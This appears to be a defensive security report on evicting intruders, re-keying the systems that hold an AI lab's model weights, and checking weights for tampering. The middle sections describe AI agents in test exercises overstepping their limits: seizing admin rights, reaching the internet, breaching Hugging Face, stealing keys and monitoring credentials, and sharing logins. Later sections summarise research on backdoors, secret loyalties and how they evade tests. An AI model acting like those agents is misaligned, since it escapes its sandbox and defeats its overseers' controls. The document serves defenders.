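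A decoy account works on the same principle. Staff create an account that looks valuable but has no real use, or leave a password for one where an intruder is likely to look, and set an alarm on any attempt to log in. Password vaults, scripts and internal wikis are sensible places for a decoy, since BRICKSTORM's operators took credentials from a vault and a script, and the intruder at Cloudflare searched the company's wiki for words such as "secret". However, an intruder who copied the directory before the eviction can compare it with the new one and may distrust a new administrator account. Decoys also don't reveal an intruder who is dormant or who already has the access they want, such as permission to read executives' mail.

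### Traces in the directory and on the wire

Active Directory sometimes keeps evidence of privileges that an intruder held only briefly. When an account joins one of the most powerful groups, the directory sets the account's admincount attribute to 1, and the value remains if the account is later removed from the group. ANSSI recommends looking for accounts that still have this value but no longer belong to any such group, then disabling them, removing them from all their groups and giving them random passwords.

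Most accounts that still carry an administrator marker after losing administrator rights will belong to people who changed jobs. But if an intruder made an ordinary account an administrator for one night, the marker may remain long after the logs have expired. The check misses an intruder who reset the marker or used an existing administrator account. ANSSI requires cleaning up the marked accounts only in its most thorough scenario, but an organization on a faster schedule could list them as part of its investigation.

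ANSSI has analysts record the traffic as the directory moves to the pivot and from there to a new controller. This traffic is unusually easy to judge because the machines have a single job, so almost any traffic unrelated to that job is suspicious. In an ordinary office network, a suspicious connection might be one of thousands.

The recording would miss both a program that stays inactive during the copy and a malicious account that is copied as part of normal replication.

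### CISA's checks after the eviction

Before an agency reconnects to the internet, CISA has it verify that every task is complete. The agency also checks that rebuilt machines have important security updates and that its staff can now monitor the cloud, including service principals and the most privileged accounts.

This catches skipped steps, a common reason evictions fail, but not steps missing from the plan. OPM could have completed every task in the Big Bang and still have had X2 in its network.

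The 60-day program that follows does more to improve the chance of detecting an intruder. Agencies limit remote connections to named administrators working from dedicated workstations, and make powerful privileges expire after a set time. They also remove unnecessary software and internet access from domain controllers. These changes make it harder for an intruder to regain control and leave fewer legitimate ways to administer the network. If only six people may connect to a domain controller, each from a known machine, a connection from a seventh person is easy to notice.

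CISA considers that comparing activity with normal administrative work, and counting how often each activity occurs, is often the only way to notice an intruder who uses ordinary tools and valid accounts. If an intruder logs in to a backup account every Tuesday while staff are recording what is normal, the monitoring may treat those logins as routine from then on. Staff should therefore ask the owner of each account what it is for, rather than rely on its past behaviour alone.

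CISA expects close monitoring for hours, days and weeks after the connection is restored, and warns that the SolarWinds intruders showed "extreme patience". CISA sets no date after which an agency may consider itself clean.

### How telecom companies declared themselves clear

Officials and companies have had to make this judgement in public after Chinese espionage against telephone networks. In early December 2024, Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, said it was impossible to predict when American carriers would fully evict a group called Salt Typhoon. Later that month, AT&T said it detected no activity by state-backed intruders in its networks. Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an outside security firm had confirmed this.

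In a very short statement, AT&T reported only that it had detected no intruder activity. Verizon's statement was better supported because it included another firm's assessment, but outsiders could not tell how much of the network that firm had searched or what it would have missed.

Singapore worded its conclusion more cautiously. In February 2026, its Cyber Security Agency announced that the espionage group UNC3886 had targeted all four of the country's main telecom operators. The agency reported that defenders had closed the group's access points and expanded monitoring, and it warned that the group might try to return. Saying that access points have been closed is narrower than saying that the network is free of intruders, and easier to defend, because defenders can confirm that they closed the ones they found.

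### Writing down the remaining risk

CISA requires agencies to report what they have done, what they have left undone and what risk remains, first to their own leaders and later to CISA. A useful report gives its readers enough detail to disagree with its conclusion. A company might write, for example:

> We have reinstalled all 12 domain controllers and 40 of our 46 network appliances. We will replace the other six by May 30, and until then they cannot reach the domain controllers. Our logs begin on January 4, when the intruder was already inside. We do not know how they got in, or how they obtained the password of one backup account. We have replaced every secret on our inventory except two signing keys, which customers' devices still need. Two teams have searched for the intruder, but both relied on the same logs. We think there is about a 15 percent chance that the intruder still has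 access.

The percentage is a judgement, so the report should state the starting probability and the chance of detection behind it. If the security team believes its *d* is 20 percent and an outside adviser thinks it is closer to 2 percent, senior managers should see both estimates. The report should also name the people responsible for the unfinished work and the events that would reopen the investigation, such as an attempt to use a retired password.

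The assessment should cover what the intruder may have taken or changed as well as whether they remain. OPM's records were so poor that the United States will probably never know what data the intruders touched during a period of about 17 months, a committee staffer told Nextgov. Krebs on Security reported that a source in US intelligence had asked whether intruders with that much access could also have granted security clearances to people who should not have had them. More than a year later, Krebs had not heard a good answer. An organization in that position should state which records it has compared with a trustworthy older copy and which it has not.

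Some damage will be permanent even if the intruder has gone. OPM could give its staff new passwords but not new fingerprints. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study* quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who expected the stolen files to remain useful to China until the people described in them grow too old to matter.

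## Re-keying the systems that hold an AI lab's model weights

An AI lab that has lost control of its identity system has to establish who can read its model weights from now on and whether anyone has changed them. Re-keying helps only with the first. Model weights are files of numbers, so an intruder who has downloaded them in readable form can run the model elsewhere indefinitely, whatever the lab does to its keys. Re-keying protects the copies the lab still holds and the models it has yet to train.

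No AI lab is publicly known to have suffered a total compromise of its identity system. The closest case is a July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI by the company's own AI agents, which are programs that let a model take actions on a computer.

### Intrusions at AI labs in 2026

OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking exercises in an isolated research environment. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package server OpenAI ran there. On June 26, some of them gained administrator rights on the server. Responders discovered this after the server failed on July 4, and had a rebuilt one running within about a day. They had blocked the flaw they knew about and removed a login that many research jobs shared. On July 8, agents used a different flaw in the rebuilt server to reach the internet, and later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

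On July 13, agents copied the key Artifactory used to sign its administrators' login tokens. They left the key material in a readable part of the server's storage, where agents in a separate test found it six days later. The stolen key still worked, so these agents could become administrators again without a back door. The same day, agents took control of a computing cluster and read 956 secrets from the service that stored passwords and keys for OpenAI's cloud systems. These included credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool.

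OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It also moved the saved versions of the research model mainly responsible, and of closely related models, into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began re-keying them. OpenAI apparently did this to contain a model that had attacked other systems, since its account describes no theft of weights.

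Hugging Face had to recover from an attack by the same agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing the affected credentials and starting a wider replacement as a precaution. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines. A lab recovering from a compromise would need a similar model on a clean, separate computer, because its own models run on the systems it no longer trusts.

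*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a security startup, broke into OpenAI's user forum. There they found a mistake in the settings of the single sign-on system, which also controls employees' access to internal systems. They took over one employee's account and reached OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report on June 24. A hostile intruder could have used the same mistake.

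Two other incidents began with tampered software from outside suppliers. Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) reports that on March 31, a system that signs OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded a malicious update. The attackers could have stolen a certificate that would make fake OpenAI applications look genuine. OpenAI saw no sign that they had, but Hackread reported that it replaced its certificates. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that after a later compromise of employees' computers, OpenAI ended all sessions on the affected accounts and replaced every credential the attacker had accessed. A related campaign hit the French lab Mistral AI, and criminals offered about 450 of its code repositories for sale.

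In these supply-chain cases, OpenAI could work from a list of accounts and certificates the attackers might have reached. After a total compromise, a lab has no such list and must start with whatever could give someone access to the weights.

### Tier 0 at an AI lab

ANSSI uses the term "trusted core" for the parts of a system whose compromise casts doubt on everything else. They include identity, administration, security monitoring and virtual machine management. At an AI lab, much of this core lies outside Active Directory. Staff can find it by the method used for domain controllers, starting with the weights and adding whatever can control access to them.

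| Part of Tier 0 | What an intruder who controls it can do |
|---|---|
| Cloud organization administrators | Grant themselves access to any storage or key in the lab's cloud accounts |
| Cluster control planes and their signing keys | Run a program on any machine in the cluster, or pass it off as one that may read the weights |
| Job schedulers | Run their own code with a training job's permissions |
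| Key-management services | Decrypt the weights, or let someone else do so |
| Storage administrators | Copy encrypted weights and old backups |
| Build systems | Add malicious code to the software that loads the weights |
| Remote-management controllers | Take over an accelerator server from outside its operating system |
| AI agents' credentials | Submit jobs, change code or read secrets as the agent |

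A cluster's control plane is the software that decides what runs on its machines, which may number in the thousands. Accelerators are the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

Re-keying should include AI agents, which are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as administrators. If an agent is allowed to change the training software without a person's approval, anyone with its credentials can reach the weights through that software. Agents can also spread credentials quickly. At OpenAI, agents posted stolen logins on an improvised message board, where agents in other tests picked them up. Staff should therefore assume that a credential issued to one agent may have reached any other agent that could communicate with it.

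Outside agent products add to the list of credentials to replace. A breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4 percent of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Such a key lets its holder use a model at the owner's expense but doesn't give access to the weights. But a lab engineer may have given the same agent a login to the lab's code or cloud storage, and that login would need replacing too.

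### What to replace first

As in ordinary re-keying, staff replace a secret only after dealing with everything that could reveal the new one. For a lab, this suggests the following order.

1. **Stop any copying.** Staff block large outgoing transfers, suspend AI agents and tell the key-management service to refuse most requests. At 1 GB per second, an intruder can copy a 2 TB model in 33 minutes, so this can't wait for an investigation.
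2. **Secure the cloud organization's administrators.** An intruder with one of these accounts could reverse every later step.
3. **Check remote-management controllers and other firmware.** A compromised controller could tamper with clean software as soon as staff install it.
4. **Rebuild the build systems and replace their software-signing keys.** The programs for the new clusters will come from these systems.
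5. **Rebuild control planes and job schedulers with new signing keys.** The key-management service relies on the control plane to identify the job that is asking for a key. With a stolen signing key, an intruder could impersonate an approved job and receive the new keys.
6. **Reset permissions in the key-management service and storage.** Staff start from an empty list and add only the people and jobs that need access.
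7. **Encrypt the weights under new keys.** By now, the intruder should have no way to ask for those keys.
8. **Issue new credentials to jobs and agents.** Leaving these until last prevents an old job from picking up a new credential while it is still running malicious code.

At OpenAI in July, agents stole Artifactory's signing key a week after responders had rebuilt the server, which supports the fifth step. As with the krbtgt key, staff have to replace a signing key again if the intruder was still active after the last replacement.

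### Two keys around the same weights

Cloud storage commonly protects large files with two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which normally never leaves the key-management service, encrypts the data key. The lab stores the encrypted data key beside the weights. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the service. The service checks that the server has permission, decrypts the data key and sends it back. The server then uses it to decrypt the weights.

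This means routine key changes take little computation. To replace the second key, the service re-encrypts only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long, and leaves the weights as they are. After an intrusion, however, replacing only the second key can leave the weights exposed. Suppose an intruder takes over a server on Monday and saves the data key that the server receives. On Friday, staff replace the second key. The stored weights are still encrypted with the data key the intruder saved, so the intruder can read them after getting back into the storage.

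| What the intruder kept | If staff replace only the second key | If staff also re-encrypt the weights with a new data key |
|---|---|---|
| The data key | Can read the stored weights if they reach the storage | Cannot read the new files |
| The second key and the old encrypted data key | Can recover the data key and do the same | Cannot read the new files |
| The data key and the encrypted weights | Can read their own copy | Can still read their own copy |
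| The decrypted weights | Can run the model | Can still run the model |

Automatic rotation in cloud key-management services usually changes only the key that encrypts the data keys. A report that every key is less than 90 days old may therefore not cover the data keys themselves. Staff also have to delete the old encrypted files and any backups of them, or the intruder can still decrypt those with the old data key. Servers that had already loaded the model hold the weights and perhaps the data key in memory, so staff need to restart them too.

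### Finding every copy

Re-encrypting a model takes surprisingly little time. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. At 5 GB per second, the work takes:

2,000 GB ÷ 5 GB per second = 400 seconds

One machine could re-encrypt the model's weights in less than seven minutes. Training produces many more files, because the lab regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. A full checkpoint also contains data that the training program needs, which might add 12 bytes per parameter and bring the total to 14 TB. Re-encrypting 500 checkpoints would take one machine 16 days, but 100 machines could do it in about four hours if the storage could keep up.

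Finding every copy of the weights is much harder. The lab may have compressed versions for customers, versions trained further for particular tasks, files cached on servers' local disks, and copies held by cloud companies or outside testers. In the 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on protecting AI systems, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common.

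OpenAI had trouble with a much smaller search. By July 23, its staff had reported that every job using the affected family of research models was shut down. On July 29, they found another checkpoint from that family still in use, with little traffic. They knew which family they were looking for and had no reason to think anyone had hidden a copy.

Staff can find exact copies of the weights by searching for files with the same hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. This search misses compressed or further-trained versions because their numbers differ. Staff can also look for unusually large files, and for jobs that kept an accelerator busy but don't appear in the inventory. The key-management service's log shows which accounts requested a data key, and each of those accounts may have made a copy. The log doesn't show copies made from weights that were already decrypted.

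Deleting an unnecessary checkpoint is safer than re-encrypting it, because a deleted file can't be stolen later. But the lab should first store some older versions offline, because it may need them to check whether anyone tampered with the weights.

### Firmware and attestation

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are ready-made copies of an operating system and its programs, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had left pieces of their hacking exercises on many machines, and staff struggled to tell these from genuine malware, so they rebuilt any system they doubted. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) covers the incident, and one of its authors argued on a SANS page that rebuilding is better than relying on a reconstruction of the attack that an AI may have partly made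 up.

Reinstalling a server from a clean image replaces the contents of its disk but not its firmware, the software stored on chips in the motherboard, network cards, accelerators and remote-management controller. Firmware starts before the operating system, and the controller keeps running when the rest of the server is off. Malicious code in firmware can survive the reinstallation and then alter the new operating system or read data passing through it.

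Hardware attestation can help staff check for this. As a server or accelerator starts, each boot stage hashes the next before running it. A protected chip records the hashes and signs them with a key it never reveals. A separate computer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware. As with a hardware security module, each signature has to cover a fresh random challenge.

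A valid attestation result is good evidence that the machine loaded the approved firmware when it started. It doesn't prove that the firmware has no flaws, or that nobody took over the machine afterwards. It also covers only the parts that were measured, so an accelerator may pass while the server's network card contains malicious code. The computer that checks the results has to be a trust anchor outside the old network, or the intruder could add their own firmware to its approved list.

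*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, calls for accelerators that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an intruder controls the server around them. It warns that an attacker who can change the firmware can turn off attestation and the protections for memory and encrypted data. It also notes gaps in current hardware. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor for some of these protections.

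Whether to keep a machine depends on how much access the intruder had. If the intruder only ran ordinary programs, reinstalling the operating system is probably enough. If the intruder had administrator rights, staff should also rewrite the firmware from the manufacturer's files and require a clean attestation result. Replacing the machine makes sense if the intruder controlled the remote-management controller and staff can't independently rewrite or measure its firmware, or if the machine still fails attestation after the firmware rewrite. Often staff can replace just the motherboard or network card and keep the accelerators, which are usually the most expensive part.

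Cloudflare replaced the equipment in one new data centre as a precaution, but a lab with thousands of accelerator servers may find no replacements available to buy. It could instead put the machines it does not trust on a separate network and use them only for models whose weights are already public.

### Prevention and recovery in security standards

Published work on protecting weights is mostly about keeping intruders out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. SecurityWeek's summary of the recommendations mentions isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that decrypts weights only inside itself. Both measures are preventive, though they would also leave fewer places to search after an intrusion.

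Security Level 5, the highest, is meant to withstand the most important operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues imagine such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft's ten categories of requirements don't include incident response or recovery, because it is meant to list measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. They expect later versions to add many other controls. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone won't get labs to this level.

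Some of the draft's measures would still make recovery easier. The draft calls for two people to authorize sensitive operations on the most important models or their keys, so an intruder with only one administrator's account could not release a key. It also calls for keeping weights in isolated enclaves and using hardware to limit how fast data can leave them.

The speed limit would help a lab work out what an intruder could have taken. If an enclave can send out at most 1 MB per second and the intruder was inside for ten days, the intruder can have sent no more than 864 GB over the network, or 43 percent of a 2 TB model. But an intruder who could compress the weights to half a byte per parameter would need to send only 500 GB, which would take less than six days. The lab should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model, and would still have to rule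 out theft on a physical disk.

Re-keying protects even less of what a lab knows about building models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes 44 ways to steal such knowledge, which is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. An intruder who has already learned a training method will still know it after the lab re-encrypts its documents.

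OpenAI's commitments after July focus on detecting and stopping dangerous behaviour by its models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe monitoring alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to decide who may isolate systems and who must approve their return to service. It restarts models case by case, with restricted network access and extra monitoring. Its published plan does not include a sequence for replacing keys or a test for whether every copy of a model has been found. A lab could write both in advance and rehearse them on a small cluster.

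### The cost of stopping

OpenAI kept its products running throughout the July incident, and the agents did not affect the systems that served customers. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

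After a total identity compromise, a lab couldn't assume its customer systems were safe. Suppose it rents 50,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each and earns $30 million a day from customers. If it goes offline for five days, the upper end of CISA's range for an eviction, it pays $12 million for idle accelerators and loses $150 million in revenue. Customers who depend on the models would also have losses, and some might not return.

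Pausing training is less disruptive. The lab can resume from a recent checkpoint, provided it trusts that checkpoint, and lose only the work done since. Pausing also makes re-keying easier, because an active training run would keep saving checkpoints under the old keys while staff are still looking for the existing checkpoints. It would make sense to stop training immediately and restart it last.

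The lab could first build a small clean cluster, load one re-encrypted model and move the customers with the most urgent needs there. This would shorten the interruption, although the cluster would probably be too small to serve everyone.

Even if the intruder has already copied the current model, the lab still has reason to shut down the old systems, though managers may object that this won't undo the theft. If the systems keep running, the intruder may still be able to read customers' requests, and could copy the next model as soon as the lab finishes training it.

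## Checking that model weights were not altered

Encrypting a model with new keys preserves any changes an intruder made to it, so the lab also has to verify that the weights are the ones it trained. Theft alone doesn't raise this problem, because copying the weights doesn't change them.

### What an intruder with administrator rights could change

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, for example by writing insecure code for certain customers. A subverted model may have a backdoor, which in AI research means hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. It may instead have a secret loyalty, which leads it to favour the attacker's interests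 in many situations without any trigger.

An intruder could cause either kind of harm without opening the weight files.

| What the intruder changes | Possible effect | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The lab serves a different model under the same name | Hashes recorded before the intrusion |
| Training data | Later training teaches the model unwanted behaviour | Hashes of the dataset, or a copy held elsewhere |
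| Training code | The same, or a weaker model | An older copy of the code from outside the lab |
| Serving code | Hidden instructions accompany every request | Rebuilding the serving software from clean code |
| Evaluation results | A faulty model appears to pass its tests | Running the tests again on clean machines |
| Hashes, logs and signatures | Altered files match altered records | Records the intruder could not reach |

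Crude changes to the weights are fairly easy to find. Banerjee and Aarne point out that setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and that adding random noise sharply raises the model's error compared with earlier checkpoints. They are more concerned about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. The poisoned model could perform normally on every standard test.

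### Comparing the files with an older record

A hash function such as SHA-256 gives a file a completely different hash if even one number among a trillion changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A lab can use this to check whether a model's weights were altered.

1. Staff set up a clean computer with a hashing program from a trusted source. On a compromised computer, an intruder could make the program display the expected answer.
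2. They connect the storage so that the computer can read but not change it, then hash every file. At 2 GB per second, a 2 TB model takes about 17 minutes.
3. They fetch a record of the hashes that the lab made before the intrusion and kept beyond the intruder's reach, such as a printed sheet in a safe or a disc that nobody can rewrite.
4. They compare every hash, including those of the configuration files, and look for files that the record doesn't list.
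5. They ask anyone with an independent copy, such as a cloud partner or an outside tester, to hash it and read out the result.
6. They repeat the check when a server loads the model, in case something changed in between.

Copies are useful evidence only if the intruder could not have changed them all. If the lab's storage updates a second data centre every night, an altered file would have replaced the good one there by morning. When two independent copies disagree, staff can't tell from the comparison which one is genuine, so they still need the dated record.

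Very large models are awkward to check as they load, because labs often send weights straight from storage to the accelerators, bypassing the main processor, where current signing tools do their checks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the accelerators instead, using a Merkle tree. The program splits the model into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains. A 2 TB model in 2 MB blocks has a million blocks and a tree about 20 levels high. If the root doesn't match the original and the lab has kept the rest of the original tree, staff can trace the mismatch to the altered block.

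Hashing doesn't work during training because the weights change constantly, so there is no earlier value to compare them with. The lab can only hash the checkpoints it saves.

### When a valid signature proves nothing

A signature proves that whoever made it had the signing key. If an intruder copied the key in April, they can alter a model in May, sign it, and backdate the signature to February. Every verification program will accept the result. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives this danger as a reason to prefer short-lived certificates.

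Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues short-lived certificates. An engineer logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate in their own name, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a check in which the user specifies the expected signer and the identity provider that must have vouched for them. However, because the certificates depend on the identity system, an intruder who has fully compromised that system could log in as the engineer and obtain a genuine certificate.

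A public log restores some of the signature's value. Sigstore records signatures in a log that anyone can add to but nobody should be able to delete from. Each new state of the log depends on all earlier entries, so observers who saved its state on March 1 can confirm that a model's entry was already there. A thief who steals the key in April can't backdate an entry to February. *Model Transparency*, the project's own documentation, says the log also makes signing events discoverable. The lab can then list every signature logged in its name since March and ask its engineers which ones they recognize.

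The lab can't tell from the log whether an engineer or an intruder made a particular entry in June. The log is also less useful if the lab runs it privately, because an intruder with administrator rights may have been able to rewrite both the log and any saved states on the same network.

Labs that don't want to publish anything about unreleased models can keep a dated record offline. Each week, two employees could print the root hash of every new checkpoint, sign and date the sheet, and leave a copy with an outside auditor. This costs almost nothing, but the record can serve as a trust anchor only if the lab started keeping it before the intrusion.

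### The OpenSSF specification

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes the main standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single file that contains the hash of every file in a model and a signature covering the whole list. This file is stored beside the model, so it works with any model format. Organizations can sign with their own certificates, a plain key or Sigstore.

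To verify a model, a user checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the hashes and compares each with the list. If any hash differs, the whole model fails verification. CoSAI advises signing as soon as training ends, because a malicious insider could alter the model between training and publication.

The software for checking model weights is still new. The OpenSSF group released version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 1.1 that October, adding support for hardware security keys. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the package "alpha", an early stage of development. In OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future*, the group's leader, Mihai Maruseac, said that version 1.2 would follow soon. Version 2 is meant to combine several signed statements about a model in one file, such as its test scores and the name of the model it derives from.

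NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, and Google's Kaggle site signs models when users upload them. Maruseac still described automatic signature checks by the programs that load models as a future possibility. Sharif notes, in an individual proposal for an internet standard, that Sigstore's model signatures do not cover where the training data came from or the model's outputs.

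Most of this work is meant for people who download published models. A lab could use the same format for its internal checkpoints, which matter more in a recovery.

### Which checkpoints to keep

Suppose a lab trained a model from January 1 to August 31 and stored a hash of each checkpoint offline on the day it was saved. In September, the lab discovers an intruder, and investigators conclude that the intrusion began no earlier than March 1.

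| Checkpoint | Does it match the offline hash? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Yes | Keep |
| February 28 | Yes | Keep, and resume training from here |
| March 31 | Yes | Replace by retraining from February 28 |
| June 30 | No | Replace in the same way, and save the file as evidence |
| August 31 | Yes | Replace in the same way |

The matching hash for the March 31 checkpoint shows that the file has not changed since that day. But the intruder may have had a month by then to alter the training code or data, and if they did, the checkpoint was already bad when staff hashed it. The June 30 file has changed since June. Staff should compare it with any other copy and count the weights that differ, because a disk error is a likely cause of one flipped bit but not of millions of altered weights.

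Resuming from February 28 means repeating 184 of the 243 days of training, or about three-quarters of the run. The lab might instead be able to check the later checkpoints by repeating only some of that work. If it saved a checkpoint every day, staff could pick 18 of the 184 days at random, rerun each from its starting checkpoint, and see whether they get the same result. This would take a tenth of the computing needed for retraining and have about a 97 percent chance of catching an intruder who had interfered on 30 of the days, but only a 10 percent chance if the intruder had interfered on a single day.

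This works only if training is exactly repeatable, which Banerjee and Aarne regard as a subject for further research. At a minimum, the lab needs a detailed record of each run. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a record that includes the random seeds, the type of accelerator, the software versions, and hashes of the training logs and output files.

### If the start date is uncertain

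Investigators may know when the intruder first appears in the logs but not when the intrusion began. If the lab's logs start on March 1 and already show the intruder active, the intrusion began by then and possibly earlier, so the February checkpoint can no longer be trusted.

More often, the lab will have only an estimate of when the intruder got in. Suppose investigators estimate a 15 percent chance that the intruder was inside by February 28 and a 4 percent chance by January 31. Resuming from the January checkpoint instead of the February one adds 28 days of training and lowers the risk by 11 percentage points. That is probably worthwhile for a model that will write software for banks and governments, but not for a small research model. The risk for both checkpoints is somewhat lower than these figures, because an intruder usually needs time to get from the first computer to the training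 systems.

### If the training data was exposed too

A clean checkpoint is little help if the lab then trains it on altered data. Staff can reuse a dataset if it matches a hash recorded before March. Otherwise they need an outside copy or have to collect the data again from its original sources. Data that the lab gathered during the intrusion, such as users' ratings of answers, has no earlier version, so leaving it out is safest.

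The intruder may also have gained access to the training data before the weights. If they could change the dataset in December, the January and February checkpoints are suspect even though their hashes match, and the lab has to start the whole run again. A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, and the training that produced the file may still have used altered data.

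A compromised model may also affect others, because labs often train new models on text that older ones wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that faults could spread this way. Maruseac described how an OpenSSF tool called GUAC could use signed records to list every model trained on a given dataset, but only if the lab had kept those records before the intrusion.

Inspecting the training data is a poor substitute for having an old copy. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Reviewers who read 100,000 random documents from a dataset of a billion would have a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any of the 250.

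Testing a suspicious batch of data separately can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 tampered examples meant to make it answer in German, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts containing a particular name and to none of the others. In another experiment, clean data raised the rate of harmful answers under one instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. A lab therefore can't clear a suspect batch by training a test model on that batch alone, because the rest of the dataset may bring out its effect.

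### Can tests of behaviour replace a matching hash?

A lab without an old record might try examining the model instead. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave well unless a trigger, such as a certain year, appeared in the prompt. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Researchers have since concentrated on finding backdoors.

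In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted backdoors and 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. One method tested about 24,000 random words and word fragments, plus the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each. It then ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that searched for the trigger by optimization never found it.

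Even the better method would do worse in practice. Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger on the list of candidates, which a lab could not do, and they expect the most dangerous triggers to be more complex than a few words. In one of their models, 97 percent of the random candidates also set off the behaviour, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative, though they suggest that a model so easy to set off is itself a warning sign.

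They also found that some backdoored models scored up to 10 percent differently from clean versions on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. A lab with a verified February checkpoint can make this comparison, but six months of legitimate training would also change the scores. The baseline has to be trustworthy. *BackFlush* (2026) criticizes an earlier method, which looks for unusual changes between checkpoints, for treating any tampering in the first ones as normal.

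Looking inside the model gives defenders more evidence. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes an exercise in which auditors searched a model for a hidden goal that researchers had planted. The teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only ask the model questions did not.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, certain internal features were reliably active when a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers already knew the trigger, however, so the result is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it beforehand. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines triggers that made models switch language. It compares the ten attention heads (small components of the network) that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that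 mattered most for the choice of language. By the paper's measure of overlap, between three and six of the ten were the same. An inspector who looks for a backdoor in a separate part of the network may therefore find nothing unusual.

Tests can detect that a model was altered, but an altered model may also pass them. If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, 100,000 random prompts have less than a 10 percent chance of triggering it. Comparing the model's hash with the one the lab recorded checks every weight at once. Tests are still worth running on every model, even if its hash matches, because they may reveal a fault that was already present when the lab recorded the hash.

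### How likely is tampering?

Six months is a long time to spend retraining a model to undo a change that may never have happened. Theft is probably more likely than tampering, because a thief only has to copy the files, while someone who tampers with a model has to understand how the lab trains it, make a change that does something useful, and keep it hidden for months.

An attacker who plants a secret loyalty in a model also needs it to survive later training. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that if the attacker plants it in the ninth month of a year's training, the remaining three months may erase it. Planting it at the very end avoids this, but labs keep updating their models after release, and those updates may erase it too. Banerjee thinks defenders have an advantage in searching for secret loyalties, because they can first test for loyalty to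 the perhaps 25 people most likely to benefit.

Banerjee and Aarne don't expect criminals to tamper with models, since stealing weights or demanding a ransom pays better. They think states are the most likely to attempt any kind of tampering. They agree with sceptics that states are unlikely to sabotage models at current levels of capability, but they expect this to change as militaries come to depend on AI.

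Planting a secret loyalty in a model may be technically easier than it seems. According to Banerjee, secret loyalties planted in two studies worked as intended without causing odd behaviour elsewhere. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into openly available models and evade tests that consist only of asking the model questions.

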